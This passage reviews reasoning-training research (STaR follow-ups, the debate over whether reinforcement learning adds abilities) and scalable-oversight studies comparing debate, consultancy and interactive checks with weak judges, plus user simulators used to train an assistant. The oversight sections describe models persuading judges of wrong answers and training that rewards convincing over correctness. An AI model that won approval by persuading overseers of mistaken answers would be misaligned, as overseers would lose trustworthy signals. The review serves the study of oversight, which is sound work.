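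If ordinary text leaves much of its reasoning unstated, a model might learn to reason from it without a set of questions. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, with Goodman as the last author, had Mistral 7B generate short rationales after every token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of web text. Training rewarded a rationale if it made the following text more probable than the average rationale at that point did. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent without training on that task. Generating so many rationales takes a lot of computation, and *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), by other researchers, trains the model in stages to work without generating them.

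Published solutions also tend to leave out failed attempts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, another paper with Goodman as the last author, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on records of computer programs searching for solutions to a number game called Countdown. The records included dead ends, and only about 57 percent reached a solution. The model still solved 51 percent of new problems, compared with 26 percent for a model trained only on ideal solutions.

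### Four behaviours that help a model improve

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), again with Goodman as last author, used Countdown to study why reinforcement learning improves some models much more than others. In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

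The researchers gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It finished with a score of about 60 percent, while Llama reached only 30 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning:

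- Verification is checking a result, for example by noticing that a product is too high.
- Backtracking is giving up an approach that does not work and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target, for example by asking which numbers divide it.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. This could explain the difference, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes uses it and succeeds. But the models also differed in other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's behaviours directly. They fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrated chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved substantially and could match or exceed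 Qwen.

Longer responses alone did not produce the gain. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent when the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length. Examples that showed the four behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples with right answers.

This appears to conflict with the LogicGuide experiment, in which bad rationales held the model back. A likely explanation is that STaR's model learned only from the rationales it kept, whereas Llama was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Llama could therefore keep a useful habit from an example without keeping the mistake. A failed attempt at Countdown can also include sensible checks and changes of approach.

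After Llama had been trained on examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made it verify and backtrack more, but set subgoals and work backwards less. Gandhi and colleagues expected other tasks to favour other behaviours.

They also tested whether Llama could learn the behaviours from more general material. Verification and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 mathematical web documents. The researchers built one training set from documents that showed the behaviours and another from documents that mostly lacked them, and a larger Qwen model rewrote both in the same format. After further training on the first set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen. After training on the second, its improvement was limited. Since Qwen rewrote both sets, its style alone cannot explain the difference. The study makes a strong case that the behaviours cause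 improvement, but only for one game and two small models.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The study also bears on a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

They often compare the trained model with the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, by a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

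pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of solving it within 16 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 256. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60 percent, the improvement is large, but the base model could already find a solution.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. In one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one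 correct rationale for 24 of them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and that training on a stronger model's output can widen it.

Some later work agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that longer training can add modest new reasoning ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. Because eight attempts are few, this test should readily count gains as new knowledge, yet the paper's subtitle describes the gains as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

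The evidence that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities comes largely from harder problems and longer training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, found that a trained model reliably solved, within 16 attempts, problems that were practically out of the base model's reach even with 1,024. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that overall scores can hide such gains. During training, some problems that the base model had failed became solvable within 256 attempts, but a larger number stopped being solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, for a model with a trillion parameters, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training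 and then levelled off, while success on a single attempt kept rising.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in the solutions the improvement occurs. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent. Both sides can cite this result, because the base model wrote nearly all of each solution but did not make the important choices by itself.

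The two views are also closer than they sound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at small tasks it can already do, which lets the model combine them into solutions the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and has only a 0.1 percent chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem on 12 percent of attempts and has an 87 percent chance of solving it within 16. Training has then put the solution within practical reach, even though the base model could already do every step. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as only one imperfect measure of what a base model contains.

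Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable when training is short or the problems are within the base model's reach. With enough training on harder problems, it can produce solutions that the base model would almost never find. The starting point can also be changed, since in Gandhi and colleagues' study a small amount of fine-tuning gave Llama habits that reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

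### STaR's influence on reasoning models

The clearest documented link between STaR and current training methods is in *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" while describing how to train a family of open models. *Tulu 3* says the method can be seen as a "simplified form" of existing approaches to bootstrapping reasoning, and cites both STaR and Quiet-STaR. Zhang and colleagues, who cite *Tulu 3*, describe such training as a standard way to produce strong mathematical reasoners.

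This shows a recognised similarity and an intellectual debt to STaR, but STaR was not the only source of the idea. Zelikman and colleagues drew on expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017 in which a model learns from the results of a slower, stronger search. Unlike STaR, newer methods commonly make wrong answers less probable instead of just discarding them, and they update the latest model instead of returning to the original.

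The connection with OpenAI's reasoning models is much less certain. According to Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), an unnamed source said that the project had similarities to STaR. Goodman, who had no affiliation with OpenAI and was not familiar with Strawberry, told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, a prospect he called "both exciting and terrifying". The internal document that Reuters saw described the project's purpose but not how it worked. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* (2024), OpenAI released the model as o1 in September 2024. The claim that o1 descends from STaR is therefore an inference from one anonymous comparison and a general resemblance between the methods.

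## 2024–2026: Training signals from weak judges and simulated people

STaR rewards a model for reaching an answer that the researchers already know, but many tasks have no known answer. Someone who asks for a long proof or a legal strategy may have to judge a response they could not have written, and may judge it wrongly. Training on those judgements rewards responses that convince the judge, even when they contain mistakes. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system.

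Goodman took up this problem at Google DeepMind. According to LawZero, he focused there on AI safety and language model post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared several oversight methods using about five million model responses. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel contributed equally, and Goodman was the tenth of eleven authors.

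### Debate, consultancy and direct answers

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. The debaters are equally capable, so each can point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss. The judge has to follow the dispute but not solve the problem. The hope is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

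In consultancy, a model argues for one answer and a weaker judge questions the model. Kenton and colleagues ran each consultancy twice, once with the model assigned the right answer and once with it assigned the wrong one. This imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

Both methods also have an open version, in which the model picks its own side.

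| Method | Who argues | Who picks the side |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nobody | – |
| Consultancy | One model | The researchers, right and wrong equally often |
| Open consultancy | One model | The model |
| Debate | Two models | The researchers |
| Open debate | Two models | One debater, whom the other must oppose |

Most earlier experiments with language models as debaters used a single reading task, in which the debaters could see an article but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. That handicap is artificial, since the researchers could have shown the judge the article. Kenton and colleagues wanted tasks that also covered a gap in reasoning ability, because a system more capable than people will presumably reason better than they do.

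The study used nine tasks, each with 128 two-choice questions. Three were reading tasks of the older kind, with a tool to check that quotations came from the article. Five were "closed" tasks, covering mathematics, logic, college subjects, very hard science questions and questions chosen to test truthfulness. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was at a disadvantage only in ability. The ninth task added images.

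Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, which was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were roughly equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5. Each debate had three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. They could reason privately before arguing.

### Where debate helped

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. Debate did less well against direct answering, in which the judge gets no help and, on reading tasks, doesn't see the article.

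| Judge | Reading tasks | Closed tasks | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally good.

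On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself, so debate recovered only some of the withheld information. The closed tasks are the better test, and the results that matter most there are for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the two judges of intermediate strength. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to make use of a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up. For the two intermediate judges, they report a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because a p-value of 0.037 for one judge out of four is not strong evidence.

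Varying the set-up made little difference. One round worked about as well as three. Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step before deciding had no effect or made its judgments worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge who reasons for itself may ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

### When the model chooses its side

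Kenton and colleagues themselves raise an objection to debate's win over consultancy: a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge is right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. A judge that ignored the consultant would do better if its own answers were even slightly more accurate than chance.

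The open versions address this objection because the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues created them by selecting existing conversations in which the model's assigned side matched its own answer to the question. That answer was correct for 88 percent of the reading questions, 84 percent of the closed questions and 71 percent of the questions with images.

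Accuracy alone is now a misleading measure. Let c be the share of questions on which the model picks the right side, w₁ the probability that it convinces the judge when it is right, and w₀ the probability that it does so when it is wrong. Then

judge's accuracy = c w₁ + (1 − c)(1 − w₀)

If the model is rewarded for convincing the judge, however, training favours right answers only to the extent that w₁ exceeds w₀. With c = 0.84 and the same credulous judge, for whom w₁ and w₀ are both 0.9, the judge is right 77 percent of the time. But right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training would reinforce whatever the model already believed. If an opponent lowers w₁ to 0.8 and w₀ to 0.5, accuracy falls slightly, to 75 percent, but right answers now earn clearly more than wrong ones.

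The experiments showed much the same pattern. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate did a little worse when the debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had not. Overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, while the weaker judges did worse with debate. The case for debate in this study is mainly that it catches confident mistakes, which may well matter more than overall accuracy in a training method.

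### Stronger debaters, and the missing training

Kenton and colleagues also asked whether judges do better as debaters improve, because oversight that works only at today's level of ability would not be scalable. They had five debaters of different strengths argue against one another in single-round debates, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. From 512 pairings they computed Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher is expected to win about 64 percent of the time.

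Kenton and colleagues rated each debater twice, once for debates where it had the right answer and once for debates where it had the wrong one. All five debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer. On the reading tasks, stronger debaters also led to more accurate judgements. On the closed tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and in their effect on accuracy, and stronger debaters did not clearly benefit more from having the right answer. The judge in this test was at least as capable as every debater, although results were somewhat similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. Kenton and colleagues call the finding weakly positive, which seems fair.

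A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not train any model on the judge's decisions. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished such training, and these debaters were only following prompts. The results could mislead in either direction. Developers had already trained the models to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers and so made debate look more effective than it is. But the judges had probably been trained far more on answering questions than on judging arguments, which would favour direct answering.

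In the study's main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 drafted each argument four times and submitted the draft it rated most persuasive, a crude substitute for training it to win. This did not make judges noticeably more accurate than a single draft did, which Kenton and colleagues consider mildly bad news for debate. They also note that experiments with language models as judges cannot show whether people could follow and correctly judge a superhuman system's arguments.

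### Later tests

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. In their debates, a proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge then labels it correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

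They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for each label combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 74 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

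The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone, in percent, and the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | Qwen3-4B (52.0) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5) | +14.0 |
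| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5) | Opus 4.5 (28.8) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant.

A wide gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairs benefited. In programming, the first and second pairs have almost the same gap, and the third has a wider one. Elasky and colleagues instead suggest that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling solutions apart. Those judges also checked much less once a critic joined in, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. Neither condition held in either pair, so the study cannot separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish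 a rule.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. The rate of these approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. That agrees with what Kenton and colleagues saw in open debate, and here the comparison was with a fair opponent. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. A single independent critique may be enough, at least for models that have not trained as debaters. Elasky and colleagues did not train their models on the verdicts either.

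It is less clear how well oversight would work on much stronger systems. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared oversight in four games. For a given gap in Elo rating, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Another approach keeps the single adviser but stops the judge from relying on the adviser's eloquence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose that a person accept a model's claim only after it has passed a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser might check it against randomly chosen requirements. If a false claim has at most a 75 percent chance of passing each check, it has at most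 a 6 percent chance of passing ten.

People make mistakes when checking, though, and models sometimes answer badly even when their claim is true. If a true claim has a 98 percent chance of passing each check, it has an 82 percent chance of passing ten in a row and only a 55 percent chance of passing thirty. Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The mathematics covers only tasks where somebody can put a limit on both kinds of error, which excludes most advice. In simulations that used a second model as the checker and involved no people, accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

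### Simulated users at humans&

Even a reliable judge of individual answers would miss much of how an everyday assistant affects people. A correct answer can still leave someone worse off later, for instance by doing work they needed to learn to do. Goodman's company, humans&, set out to build AI that works with people and extends their abilities instead of replacing them. NeuronFeed's *humans&* reports that the company announced a first funding round of $480 million on January 20, 2026, at a valuation of $4.48 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and the investment firm GV.

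Effects on people take weeks or months to appear, and training an assistant requires far more conversations than volunteers could provide. A user simulator, a model trained to behave like a person, can avoid both problems. The assistant talks to the simulated person, who reacts and carries on, and reinforcement learning rewards the assistant based on the outcome. The Roleplayer in STaR-GATE filled a simple version of this role.

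humans& used a simulator called Persimmon to train its assistant Ampersand, which dates from October 2026. Goodman described the method as training on "rich social simulation over long term outcomes". The results were mixed. Ampersand was prone to coaching that users did not want, and it scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable on a test of teamwork. These results also concern simulated users, so they do not show whether real people fare better with Ampersand over time.

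A simulator can mislead training just as a weak judge can. If simulated people welcome advice more readily than real people do, an assistant will learn to give too much of it and still score well on a test that uses the same simulator. More training makes the problem worse, because the assistant fits the simulated people's preferences more closely. The model of biased agents that Goodman helped develop in 2016 suggests another problem. Simulated people who never give in to temptation or forget a plan would be a poor guide to what helps people who do, but simulated people with realistic failings may reward the assistant for indulging their mistakes.

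In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) say that how to measure a simulator's quality is still an open question. They propose judging a simulator by the assistants it produces. They train assistants by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator, and then measure how well each one works with real people. A simulator could hold convincing conversations and still score badly if it misrepresents the reactions that the assistant needs to learn from.
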